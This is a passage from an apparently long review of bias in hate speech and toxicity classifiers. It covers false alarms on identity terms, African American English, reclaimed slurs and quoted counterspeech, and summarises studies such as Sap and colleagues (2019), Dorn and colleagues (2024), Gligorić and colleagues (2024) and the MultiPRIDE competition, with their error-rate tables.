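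This pattern did not appear when the team ran the same analysis on the original study's results, so they concluded that their own thresholds must be responsible. They had set each detector's threshold to maximize F1 across all the texts. But every group shares that threshold, so it can flag one group's harmless texts more often only if those texts already score higher than other groups' harmless texts. If the thresholds are responsible, the detectors probably still had a bias that the original thresholds hid.

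Nearly all the detectors may also have failed on texts about gay people because of a mistake in assembling or labelling the texts for this one group. The 87 and 508 flags add up to 595, but the new dataset contains only 314 texts about gay people and the original one only 222. The paper does not explain the difference. The rerun is therefore weak evidence of how often Perspective API makes this error, though Perspective API's false positive about gay people being "awesome" fits the mechanism.

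### Is the target real evidence?

One could argue that a classifier should use identity terms. Hate speech has to target a group, so a post that mentions none is less likely to be hateful. In the Wikipedia data, most comments with "gay" were toxic, so a classifier that ignored the word would lose information.

Naming a target group is not enough to make a post hateful. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) separately measures a word's *necessity* and *sufficiency* for the hateful label. A word has high necessity if changing it would make the classifier withdraw the label, and high sufficiency if the word alone is enough to produce it. A good hate speech classifier should give identity terms high necessity and low sufficiency.

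The study compared classifiers trained on hate labels with others trained on broader abuse labels. In all but one classifier, "Muslims" had high sufficiency, so a neutral text could be classified as hateful merely because it contained the word. "Women" had much lower sufficiency. Classifiers with higher sufficiency for a group's name also made more mistakes on *HateCheck*'s neutral and positive sentences about that group. By contrast, the classifier with the highest necessity made the fewest mistakes on abuse aimed at objects, individuals or groups that are not protected, such as a profession.

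A classifier that only adds up word weights can distinguish some hateful posts from harmless ones. Suppose the starting value is −2 and "gay" and "disgusting" each add 1.5. "My gay neighbour brought cake" and "This soup is disgusting" both score 0.38, while "Gay people are disgusting" scores 0.73, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the hateful post is flagged. But "The toilets in the gay bar are disgusting" also scores 0.73. To classify that post correctly, a classifier has to learn what "disgusting" refers to, which requires harmless training posts that contain both words.

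The correlation may hold in the training data but not on a site that uses the classifier. On a hypothetical support forum for gay teenagers, 20 of 1,000 comments containing the word "gay" might be toxic. At the rate in the Wikipedia data, 576 would be. The word's log-odds weight depends on how often harmless comments contain it, and on such a forum they would contain it frequently.

In *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) studied how these correlations vary between platforms. They used four datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront, whose builders had avoided searching for posts by keyword. They ranked words and word fragments by how strongly they were associated with the hateful label. On Gab, seven of the top ten were ordinary names for groups or religions, such as "jews", "muslim" and "women". Six of Stormfront's top ten were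 also such names, mostly about race. Reddit's top ten included "gay" and "women", while Twitter's, from Founta and colleagues' data, had no such names. The identity terms that become clues therefore depend on whom a platform's users attack and what else they talk about.

Two annotators then sorted the 200 strongest clues into *authentic* ones, which may carry hostility themselves (such as "disgusting" and most slurs), and *spurious* ones, which do not (such as identity terms, "people" and "streets"). Calling a clue spurious is partly a value judgment, because its statistical association with hateful posts is real. This objection applies most strongly to the words Ramponi and Tonelli include merely because the association is undesirable.

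They also fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and measured the false positive rate on posts with spurious identity terms. The model trained on Twitter wrongly flagged 11% of such posts on Twitter, but 42% on Gab and 40% on Stormfront. They then replaced 40 identity words and word fragments in the training posts with a single placeholder, so that BERT could no longer learn which label went with which group.

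| Average over the datasets | F1, ordinary training | F1, identity terms hidden | False positive rate, ordinary training | False positive rate, identity terms hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested on the same platform | 73.6 | 72.3 | 17.4% | 9.1% |
| Tested on another platform | 64.0 | 62.0 | 23.6% | 11.8% |

Training BERT without the identity terms cut its false positive rate on posts containing them by about half. It lowered F1 by only one to two points on average, so most of BERT's ability to detect hate speech did not depend on those terms. The terms were more useful on some datasets than on others. Without them, F1 rose slightly on Reddit, but the model trained on Twitter lost 4.6 points on Stormfront.

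## Why African American English is flagged more often

Hiding identity terms from a classifier doesn't prevent a false alarm on a post such as "My brother be working late Fridays, so we finna eat without him", where only the dialect could raise the score. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", so the two sentences have the same meaning and neither insults anyone.

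To find out how common this is, researchers need many tweets in both AAE and other varieties of English. Twitter records neither the dialect nor the race of its users, so most of this research relies on one statistical model that infers dialect from words.

### Inferring dialect

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the model from 59.2 million tweets that 2.8 million people in the United States sent in 2013 with their location attached. For each tweet, they looked up the census block group it came from, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and recorded the shares of residents who were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares over each user's tweets.

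The model learns four vocabularies, one for each census category. It assumes that every word in a tweet comes from one of them, and it keeps reassigning words until the vocabularies settle:

probability of vocabulary k ∝ (frequency of the word in vocabulary k) × (Nₖ + 10πₖ) / (N + 10)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", N is the number of other words in the tweet, Nₖ is how many of them currently belong to vocabulary k, and πₖ is the share of category k in the user's neighbourhood. The 10 is a setting that makes the neighbourhood count as much as ten words. Suppose a user lives where 70% of residents are Black and writes a tweet with ten other words. The last factor for the Black-aligned vocabulary is 7/20, or 0.35, if none of those words belongs to it, and 17/20, or 0.85, if all of them do. The model can therefore treat some of a person's tweets as AAE and not others.

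After training, the model can score any tweet from its words alone. Researchers treat the Black-aligned share of a tweet as the probability that it is in AAE, and often count a tweet as AAE only if that share is above 80%. They compare these tweets with tweets in *White-aligned English*.

Blodgett and her co-authors checked the model against features of AAE that linguists had documented. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as common. Three grammatical constructions, including the "be" in "my brother be working", were 9 to 14 times as common in Black-aligned tweets as in White-aligned ones.

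So the model does detect AAE, but it is a poor guide to the writer's race. The census figures describe people's neighbours, and Blodgett and colleagues call them only a "rough proxy" for the author. Dialect and race are also only loosely related. When Sap, Card and colleagues compared AAE scores with users' self-reported race, the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. Short tweets also give the model little information. In Ghimire's (2025) sample for *How AI Fails*, a tweet that reads only "Smh" ("shaking my head") has an AAE score of 90%.

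The most Black-aligned words include respelled swear words such as "axx" and "bxtch". A tweet can therefore get a high African American English score partly because of the same words that make annotators call it offensive.

### Labels and error rates

Sap, Card and colleagues calculated the AAE score of every tweet in two of the datasets described earlier, the one Davidson and colleagues published in 2017 and the one by Founta and colleagues. They then correlated the scores with the annotators' labels.

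| Dataset | Label | Correlation with AAE score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | −0.06 |
| | Offensive | 0.42 |
| | Neither | −0.41 |
| Founta | Hateful | 0.14 |
| | Abusive | 0.35 |
| | Spam | −0.10 |
| | Normal | −0.31 |

AAE correlates mainly with labels for offensiveness. In the Davidson data, AAE tweets were if anything slightly less likely than others to be labeled "hate speech". In the Founta data, the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label falls from 0.14 to 0.05 when tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final -a, the form many Black speakers use among themselves, are removed. Almost all the other correlations held up when this check was repeated for every word in the vocabulary. But removing one word at a time leaves the other swear words in place, so the check can't rule out that swearing as a whole produces the correlation.

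The team then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors on AAE and White-aligned test tweets.

| Label wrongly given by the classifier | AAE | White-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson (2017), "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson (2017), "hate speech" | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson (2017), "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, "hateful" | 1.7% | 0.8% |
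| Founta, "normal" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The 46.3% is the false positive rate for the label "offensive". The classifier gave that label to almost half of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive. These tweets include some hate speech, so some of the false positives are presumably hateful tweets that the classifier put in the milder class. For the label "hate speech", White-aligned tweets had the higher false positive rate.

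The same classifier was 94.3% accurate on AAE tweets and 87.5% accurate on White-aligned ones. It could combine 94.3% accuracy on AAE tweets with a 46.3% false-positive rate only if very few AAE tweets in the test set had a label other than "offensive". The classifier mislabeled 5.7% of all AAE tweets, so the tweets used to calculate the 46.3% rate can be at most 5.7 / 46.3 of them, or about one in eight. In a test set of about 3,700 tweets, that is a few hundred at most. Such data therefore gives a classifier hardly any examples of inoffensive AAE to train on.

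Sap, Card and colleagues also ran the classifiers on unlabeled tweets. On Blodgett and colleagues' tweets, the classifier trained on the Davidson data gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. On tweets by 374 African Americans and 3,184 White people who had stated their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0% and 13.5%, so the classifier rated tweets by African Americans about 1.5 times as likely to be offensive. This gap is narrower than the one between dialects, as expected if many Black users' tweets are not in AAE.

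### Five datasets and two words

Thomas Davidson, who had led the work on the 2017 dataset, re-examined it with Bhattacharya and Weber in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They trained logistic regression classifiers on five sets of tweets: those by Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues; Waseem's smaller follow-up, which feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled; and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. They then applied each classifier to tweets by people whose language was, on average, at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% White-aligned.

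| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
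| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Only the racism label in Waseem and Hovy's data went clearly the other way, and that classifier hardly ever used it.

The ratio of 2.6 for hate speech seems to conflict with the slightly negative correlation in the same dataset. The likely reason is that every tweet in the dataset contains a term from Hatebase, and in White-aligned tweets that term is more often a hostile slur. Ordinary tweets seldom contain such a term, but when they do, it is often the n-word with a final -a. That form is 15 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets, and the classifier often treats it as hate speech.

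To allow for such differences in vocabulary, the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same word. They did this once for the n-word with a final -a and once for "bitch". The results for the two largest datasets were:

| Word and training data | Hate label, Black-aligned | Hate label, White-aligned | Offensive or abusive, Black-aligned | Offensive or abusive, White-aligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
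| N-word, Davidson (2017) | 57.8% | 64.5% | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| N-word, Founta | 91.2% | 93.0% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| "Bitch", Davidson (2017) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| "Bitch", Founta | 7.4% | 2.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber conclude that the disparities mostly persist, though they are generally smaller. This holds for each label separately. With the Founta data, for example, Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" were 2.7 times as likely as White-aligned ones to be labelled hateful. But when the two labels are combined, these classifiers flag practically every tweet with either word, whichever group it comes from, so there is no longer a disparity in whether a tweet gets flagged at all. The disparity persists more clearly in the classifiers trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and on Waseem's, which labelled Black-aligned tweets with the n-word as sexist about 1.5 times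 as often as White-aligned ones.

The n-word and "bitch" explain only part of the overall gap. The classifier trained on the 2017 data flagged about 22% of Black-aligned tweets and 8% of White-aligned ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of White-aligned tweets, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged all of these tweets, the two words would account for at most about 3.5 points. The rest must come from other features, which may include plurals and respellings of the same words.

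### Sampling, annotators, swearing and grammar

Keyword searches are one source of the problem. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber note that the Hatebase search brought in too many AAE tweets because a few of its terms are common in AAE and appeared on Twitter much more often than the others. The search selected those tweets because they contained a supposed hate term, so the classifier's examples of AAE were mostly tweets that annotators found offensive. The word "gay" had a similar problem in the Wikipedia data, but here a whole dialect lacks harmless examples.

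Giving both dialects the same mix of classes does not remove the gap, however. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (Iftimie and Zinn, 2025; written in 2020) compares RoBERTa models trained on two selections from the Founta data. In the first, AAE tweets were more often abusive than White-aligned ones, as in the full dataset, and the false positive rate for "abusive" was 8.9% on AAE tweets and 4.5% on White-aligned ones. In the second, both dialects had the same proportions of normal, abusive, hateful and spam tweets, and the rates were 10.7% and 4.9%. The unequal proportions were therefore not the main cause, at least in this dataset. The wording of the tweets and their labels remain possible causes, because the selection changed neither.

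Some of the labels reflect annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect. In an experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, crowdworkers were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Choosing annotators for their expertise may not be enough, since a classifier trained on labels from activists chosen this way still called Black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as White-aligned ones.

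In the Founta dataset, the link between African American English (AAE) and abuse labels comes largely from one set of swear words. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) sorted the vocabulary of about 75,000 tweets from this dataset into 30 topics. Most topics had little association with either AAE or abuse labels, but one, made up of words such as "ass", "bitch" and the n-word, was strongly associated with both. Many of the tweets typical of this topic attack nobody, such as one whose writer complains about having to be in "dusty ass" Mississippi. A second topic, with other swear words and pornography, was also common in tweets labeled abusive but slightly less common in AAE.

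Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, directly tested the effect of swearing. They trained one BERT model on the Davidson data and another on the Founta data, then applied both to 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 90%. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning, such as "ass" with "butt".

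| Share of AAE tweets with the label | All 50,000 tweets | Tweets with swear words | The same tweets, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson model, "offensive" | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson model, "hate speech" | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Founta model, "abusive" | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta model, "hateful" | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Rewording had the clearest effect on the "hateful" label, whose use fell by four fifths. The two models still flagged 66% and 57% of the reworded tweets. Both flagged the reworded tweet "Nah you my man bruh", although it is plainly friendly and contains no swear word.

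Imperfect rewording explains some of these flags. The team checked 50 reworded tweets by hand and found that 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Even if the models flagged all of the other 22%, they must still have flagged about 56% and 44% of the properly reworded tweets. The team had no labels for those tweets, so some may be real insults.

Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the swear-word experiment in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*. They too found that the models flagged fewer tweets after rewording, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the list of replacement words. They could not recreate the original list exactly, so the figures in the table are less certain than the direction of the effect. The experiment by Harris and colleagues shows that swear words get AAE tweets flagged, but it cannot show how much of the gap between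 the dialects is due to swearing, because they did not reword any White-aligned tweets.

To examine grammar, Harris and colleagues compiled a list of words and phrases in four categories, with entries such as "finna", "he be", "ain't" and "don't never". Tweets containing these terms got much the same labels as AAE tweets in general. The Davidson model labeled between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28.5% of all AAE tweets. The team concludes that these categories have little effect on the labels.

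This is weak evidence that grammar doesn't matter, because all the tweets in the comparison already had a very high AAE score. A model that penalised every AAE tweet equally would produce the same result. The list also includes phrases containing "bitches" or the n-word, and one category had only 138 tweets. A better test would compare sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "She at the library studying" and "She is at the library studying", a pair from Ghimire's tool for demonstrating bias. Harris and colleagues themselves recommend comparisons with Standard American English.

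Other language software also has trouble with AAE, even in tasks unrelated to offensiveness. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular language-identification program classified 13.2% of Black-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of White-aligned ones, although nearly all the tweets they checked were English. Unfamiliar spelling and grammar can therefore cause errors by themselves, but this doesn't prove that they raise toxicity scores. Resende and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tried to isolate the effect of AAE expressions in tweets, YouTube data and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the six toxicity and sentiment tools they tested still showed a bias after they controlled for parts of speech, vocabulary categories and the meaning of each utterance, so those differences are unlikely to be the whole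 explanation.

### Are tweets equally toxic in both dialects?

Many of these results count as evidence of bias only if AAE and White-aligned tweets are equally toxic on average. If 20% of AAE tweets and 10% of White-aligned tweets were offensive, a perfect classifier would flag AAE tweets twice as often. Sap, Card and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that checking it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms for profane and toxic speech.

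Whether the assumption holds depends on what "toxic" means. If it means containing swear words, the figures for "bitch" and the n-word suggest that the assumption is false, though this is uncertain because the dialect model may have classified tweets as AAE partly because they contained those words. If "toxic" means attacking someone, counting swear words is a poor test, since people also swear at objects and greet friends with reclaimed slurs. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber expected more racist hate speech in White-aligned tweets than in AAE tweets, because African Americans are so often its targets.

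| Result | Does it need equal toxicity? | Other weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlations between AAE scores and labels | Yes, as evidence of bias | Neither dataset is a random sample of either dialect |
| False positive rates on labelled tweets | No | They take the annotators' labels as correct |
| Ratios on unlabelled tweets | Yes | They depend on the dialect model or on self-reported race |
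| Comparison of tweets with the same word | Yes, among the tweets with that word | The other words in the tweets still differ |
| Rewording of swear words | No | No White-aligned tweets for comparison |

The 46.3% and 9.0% figures are therefore stronger evidence than the better-known statement that classifiers flag AAE "twice as often". The true gap could be larger if annotators wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets as offensive.

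The two kinds of result also correspond to different ideas of fairness. A ratio of 1 means that a classifier flags both dialects equally often, while equality of odds means only that its error rates are the same for both. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey of research on bias in language software, notes that "racial bias" does not mean the same thing in all studies of African American English.

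### Later tests

Ghimire tested toxic-bert, a BERT model trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition rather than on any of the Twitter datasets. Its average toxicity score was 0.28 on 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 on 10,000 tweets in Standard American English. Because the model was not trained on the Twitter datasets, this gap does not depend on the keywords used to build them. About half of the AAE tweets scored below 0.05, so a minority with high scores must account for most of the difference. For "identity hate", the label closest to hate speech, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. Both are very low, though the AAE average is almost nine times as high. Ghimire also reports higher false positive rates for AAE at nearly every threshold, but he calculated them by treating all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so they are only the shares of tweets flagged. Like the ratios from 2019, they are a fair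 comparison only if the two sets of tweets are equally toxic.

Dees (2025) avoided the assumption in a master's thesis, *Language, Identity, and Bias*, by labelling tweets by hand. Dees ran DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the Davidson data, on 1.1 million AAE tweets and then checked 500 from each predicted class. The F1 scores were low, which shows that the model performs badly on AAE. Without a matching set of White-aligned tweets, the study can't show whether it performs better on other varieties. Its F1 score for hate speech might be low on any ordinary tweets, because real hate speech is rare in them. Both Ghimire and Dees took their AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, so they tested the models on slang from 2013.

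Software that detects emotions makes a related error. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the SpanEmo model had a false positive rate of 25% on tweets with few features of African American English (AAE) and 60% on tweets with many. The best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE, and joy less often. Detecting emotion is a different task from detecting hate, but a classifier that misreads AAE as angry could also treat it as abusive.

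Comparing the two dialects using labels from human annotators who know AAE would settle the size of the gap, but few studies have done this. A review from October 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, still relies mainly on the two studies from 2019 for its claim that classifiers penalise AAE.

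## Reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and replies to abuse

A classifier that flags "I am a gay man" is wrong whoever wrote it, but whether a post containing a slur is hateful can depend on the writer. Suppose a woman posts "All the dykes are here tonight" under a photo of herself and her friends in a lesbian bar. She is using a reclaimed slur warmly. If a man outside the bar posts the same words to his followers, he may be inviting them to harass the women inside. However much training data it has, a classifier that receives only the text has to give both posts the same score, so it will get one of them wrong at any threshold.

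Quoted abuse is a different problem because the text itself can show that the writer isn't attacking anyone. "A man on the bus called me a dyke and nobody said a word" repeats a slur to report an attack, and a classifier could in principle recognize that from the words alone. The same is true of most *counterspeech*, replies that challenge hateful speech, often by quoting it.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

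In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective API on tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. It rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The team drew on linguists' work on *mock impoliteness*, the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people exchange, partly to cope with hostility from others. When they read the tweets, they found words that are usually offensive but have a different meaning among LGBTQ people, a meaning Perspective API had failed to recognise.

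However, an account's toxicity level doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. Toxicity is different from hate speech, so a drag queen who swears often could score higher than a racist who writes politely, even when the tool works correctly. The wrongly scored tweets are better evidence that the tool makes mistakes about LGBTQ speech.

In tests on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, two other classifiers rated examples with reclaimed slurs as the most toxic, but some examples of other slang scored just as high. Many of these were drag expressions such as "throw shade", which come from Black and Latino communities.

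### The same sentence from two authors

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, measured how much it matters who wrote a post. "Gender-queer" is their umbrella term for people outside conventional gender norms, including transgender and non-binary people. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and picked out tweets that seemed to use a slur harmlessly but that the classifier Detoxify rated highly toxic. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight slurs into each.

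Six gender-queer annotators, two to a sentence, judged each sentence twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group named by the slur and once assuming that the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from a member of the group and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. The sentences they considered harmful from a member mostly applied the slur to somebody else. They considered outsiders' sentences less harmful when these quoted the slur, discussed it or defended someone against it.

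The instructions produced part of this gap. Nine of the eleven criteria for harm, including the use of a slur as an insult, applied only to outsiders, so the annotators were applying a rule about who may say what as well as reporting their own reactions. If the rule is right, though, about two thirds of the sentences are harmful when an outsider writes them and harmless when a member does, and a classifier without information about the author must mislabel them in one of the two cases.

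Perspective API and Detoxify did badly in both. They caught at most 47% of the sentences that were harmful from an outsider, and most of the sentences they flagged were harmless from a member. The team also tested three large language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which received the definition of harm along with each sentence. The published precision and recall allow a rough estimate of their false positive rates:

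false positives = true positives × (1 − precision) / precision

| Model, not told who the author is | Precision, author is a member | Recall, author is a member | Estimated false positive rate | Same, for sentences clearly written by a member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 80% | 60% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 70% | 45% |
| Mistral | 0.24 | 0.65 | 40% | 30% |

The last column covers 464 sentences that show the author belongs to the group, for example by saying "some of us". Dorn and colleagues report that the models did worst on these, with F1 scores of at most 0.24, and conclude that the models could not use such clues. But the recall figures are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that only about 15 of these sentences were harmful. With so few harmful sentences, even a modest false positive rate makes precision and F1 very low. The estimated false positive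 rates are lower on these sentences than on the full set, so the models may have used the clues a little, though they still flagged far too many harmless sentences.

LLaMA 2's estimated false positive rate stayed above 70% even when the prompt stated that the author belonged to the group. Adding four worked examples with explanations lowered the rate to about 20%, but recall also fell, from 0.90 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 improved similarly, to a false positive rate of about 35%.

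The models' scores also depended heavily on which slur a post contained. When the prompt gave no information about the author, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The share for the models fell as the prompt supplied more context.

All these error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary tweets with slurs, because the team chose tweets that a classifier had already misjudged. That classifier was Detoxify, so its error rate is probably inflated the most.

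### Using a phrase and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the phrase to attack Jews. Someone who replies "The claim that Jews are born greedy goes back to medieval stereotypes" only mentions it.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, took pairs of this kind from two existing collections of hateful statements and experts' replies. They first had three GPT models classify each text as using or mentioning hateful language. GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but mistook a mention for a use in 20% of the replies. They then had these models and several ordinary classifiers label each text as hate speech or not.

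| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective API, identity attack | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective API, toxicity | 20% | 37% |
| Perspective API, insult | 4% | 61% |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The figures correspond to a test set of about 90 replies, and most have a margin of error of 5 to 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the better classifiers is uncertain. Perspective API's insult score flagged few replies mainly because it flagged few posts of any kind.

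Perspective API made this error far more often in *HateCheck*. Differences in the replies probably explain much of the gap. Across all the pairs Gligorić and colleagues examined, including some about misinformation, the longest run of words a reply shared with the original statement averaged about three and a half words. Many of the experts had answered a claim without repeating much of it, which leaves less for a classifier to flag. People who quote the abuse in full, perhaps to show others exactly what somebody wrote, run a higher risk of a false alarm. Gligorić and colleagues found more errors on replies with quotation marks, but the hate speech figures for this seem to rest on seven replies, so GPT-4's 29% error rate would be two errors.

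GPT-4's rate of wrongly flagging replies to hate also depended on the group under attack. The rate was 12% when the hate targeted Jews, 9% when it targeted people of colour and under 1% when it targeted migrants. This resembles the identity-term false positives described earlier, except that it affects people defending the group.

Two findings suggest that confusing mention with use causes many of these errors. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies whose mentions it had mistaken for uses, but only 5% of the others (these figures include replies to misinformation). This alone is weak evidence, since an oddly worded reply could cause both mistakes. But the team also found fewer false alarms when it explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and had it reason step by step, first about whether the text used or mentioned the language and then about whether it was hateful. The share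 of replies wrongly flagged as hate fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. The explanation alone lowered the false positive rate to 5.4%, and the examples alone to 5.0%.

People can exploit such an exemption. Someone who wants to spread a slur can put it in quotation marks or pretend to be shocked by it, and users can harass political opponents under the guise of counterspeech. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge both risks, but the hateful statements they tested were all sincere uses, so the small drop in detection doesn't show how well the instructions would work against people trying to evade them.

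Even a classifier that could recognize quotation would sometimes lack the facts needed to judge a post. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines the posts on which Perspective API and human annotators differed most about slurs. In some, the writer repeated or combined several slurs, which annotators recognized as quotation or reclamation. In others, the slur had an unrelated meaning, such as "cigarette" in British usage. Other posts gave too little context.

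### MultiPRIDE

*MultiPRIDE* was a 2026 competition on recognising reclaimed slurs, which also tested whether information about a post's author helps. It was part of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language software. The data were 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022 in Italian, Spanish and English (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). The organisers searched for words connected with LGBTQ people, many of them slurs, and favoured posts with positive terms such as "pride" and "rainbow", where they expected more reclamation. Five native speakers labelled each post as reclaimed use or not, and the majority decided. The organisers tried to balance the annotators by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ.

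Nineteen teams took part. One task gave them only the text, and the other also gave them the author's profile biography, which was available for Italian and Spanish but not for English.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators (α) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, text only | 0.898 | 0.778 | 0.642 |
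| Best macro F1, text and biography | 0.902 | 0.738 | Not tested |

Macro F1 overstates how well these systems recognise reclaimed posts, because it also counts posts that are not reclaimed, which are more common and easier to recognise. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara) also reports scores for each class. Its English system had a macro F1 of 0.62, close to the best, but an F1 of only 0.31 on reclaimed posts. It found about a third of the reclaimed posts, and fewer than a third of the posts it labelled as reclaimed were correctly labelled. The F1 on reclaimed posts was 0.52 in Spanish and 0.81 in Italian.

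Agreement among the English annotators was also low. In one tweet labelled as reclaimed, the writer says they use a slur for trans people only when working on their cars, which is not reclamation in any ordinary sense. A low score against such labels may be due as much to unreliable labels as to the system's mistakes.

The high Italian scores are partly due to vocabulary. In the test posts, "forcio", "forci" and "forcia", playful respellings of a slur for gay people, appeared only in reclaimed uses. "Trans", an ordinary identity term, appeared in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others. A system could do well by learning which word goes with which label, the same shortcut that makes other classifiers flag "gay". The competition also didn't measure how many harmless posts a hate speech detector would flag, because posts labeled "not reclaimed" aren't necessarily hateful. In one of them, a Spanish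 speaker complains that people at a Pride parade shouted a slur at him.

Users' biographies did little to help systems recognize reclaimed slurs. Ferrando and colleagues could compare 24 systems, including their own baselines, with and without biographies. Scores rose in 9 cases and fell in 15, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.03 to a loss of 0.15. Some teams blamed biographies such as "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't indicate whether someone is reclaiming a slur.

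Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to extract more information from the biographies. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, to label tweets whose authors seemed, from the tweet and biography, to belong to or support the LGBTQ community. It applied this label to about 40% of the posts. They trained one network to predict the label and combined it with another that detected reclaimed slurs. On their development data, the combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single network given the same tweets and biographies. Neither difference was statistically significant.

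### Should a classifier know who is writing?

The judgments of Dorn and colleagues' annotators are the best argument for telling a system who wrote a post. If the same sentence is usually harmless from a lesbian and harmful from an outsider, a system without that information will either silence lesbians or leave them exposed to abuse. MultiPRIDE's results don't refute this, because a biography is a poor substitute for knowing who someone is, and posts selected for words like "pride" already contain much of the information a biography might add. In an earlier EVALITA competition, on detecting people's stance on a topic, contextual information produced large gains.

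But if a platform asks users for this information, some will lie. A man who wants to abuse gay people could tick a box or add a rainbow flag to his profile to get the exemption. People who can't safely come out wouldn't get it, though they may depend on online communities more than anyone.

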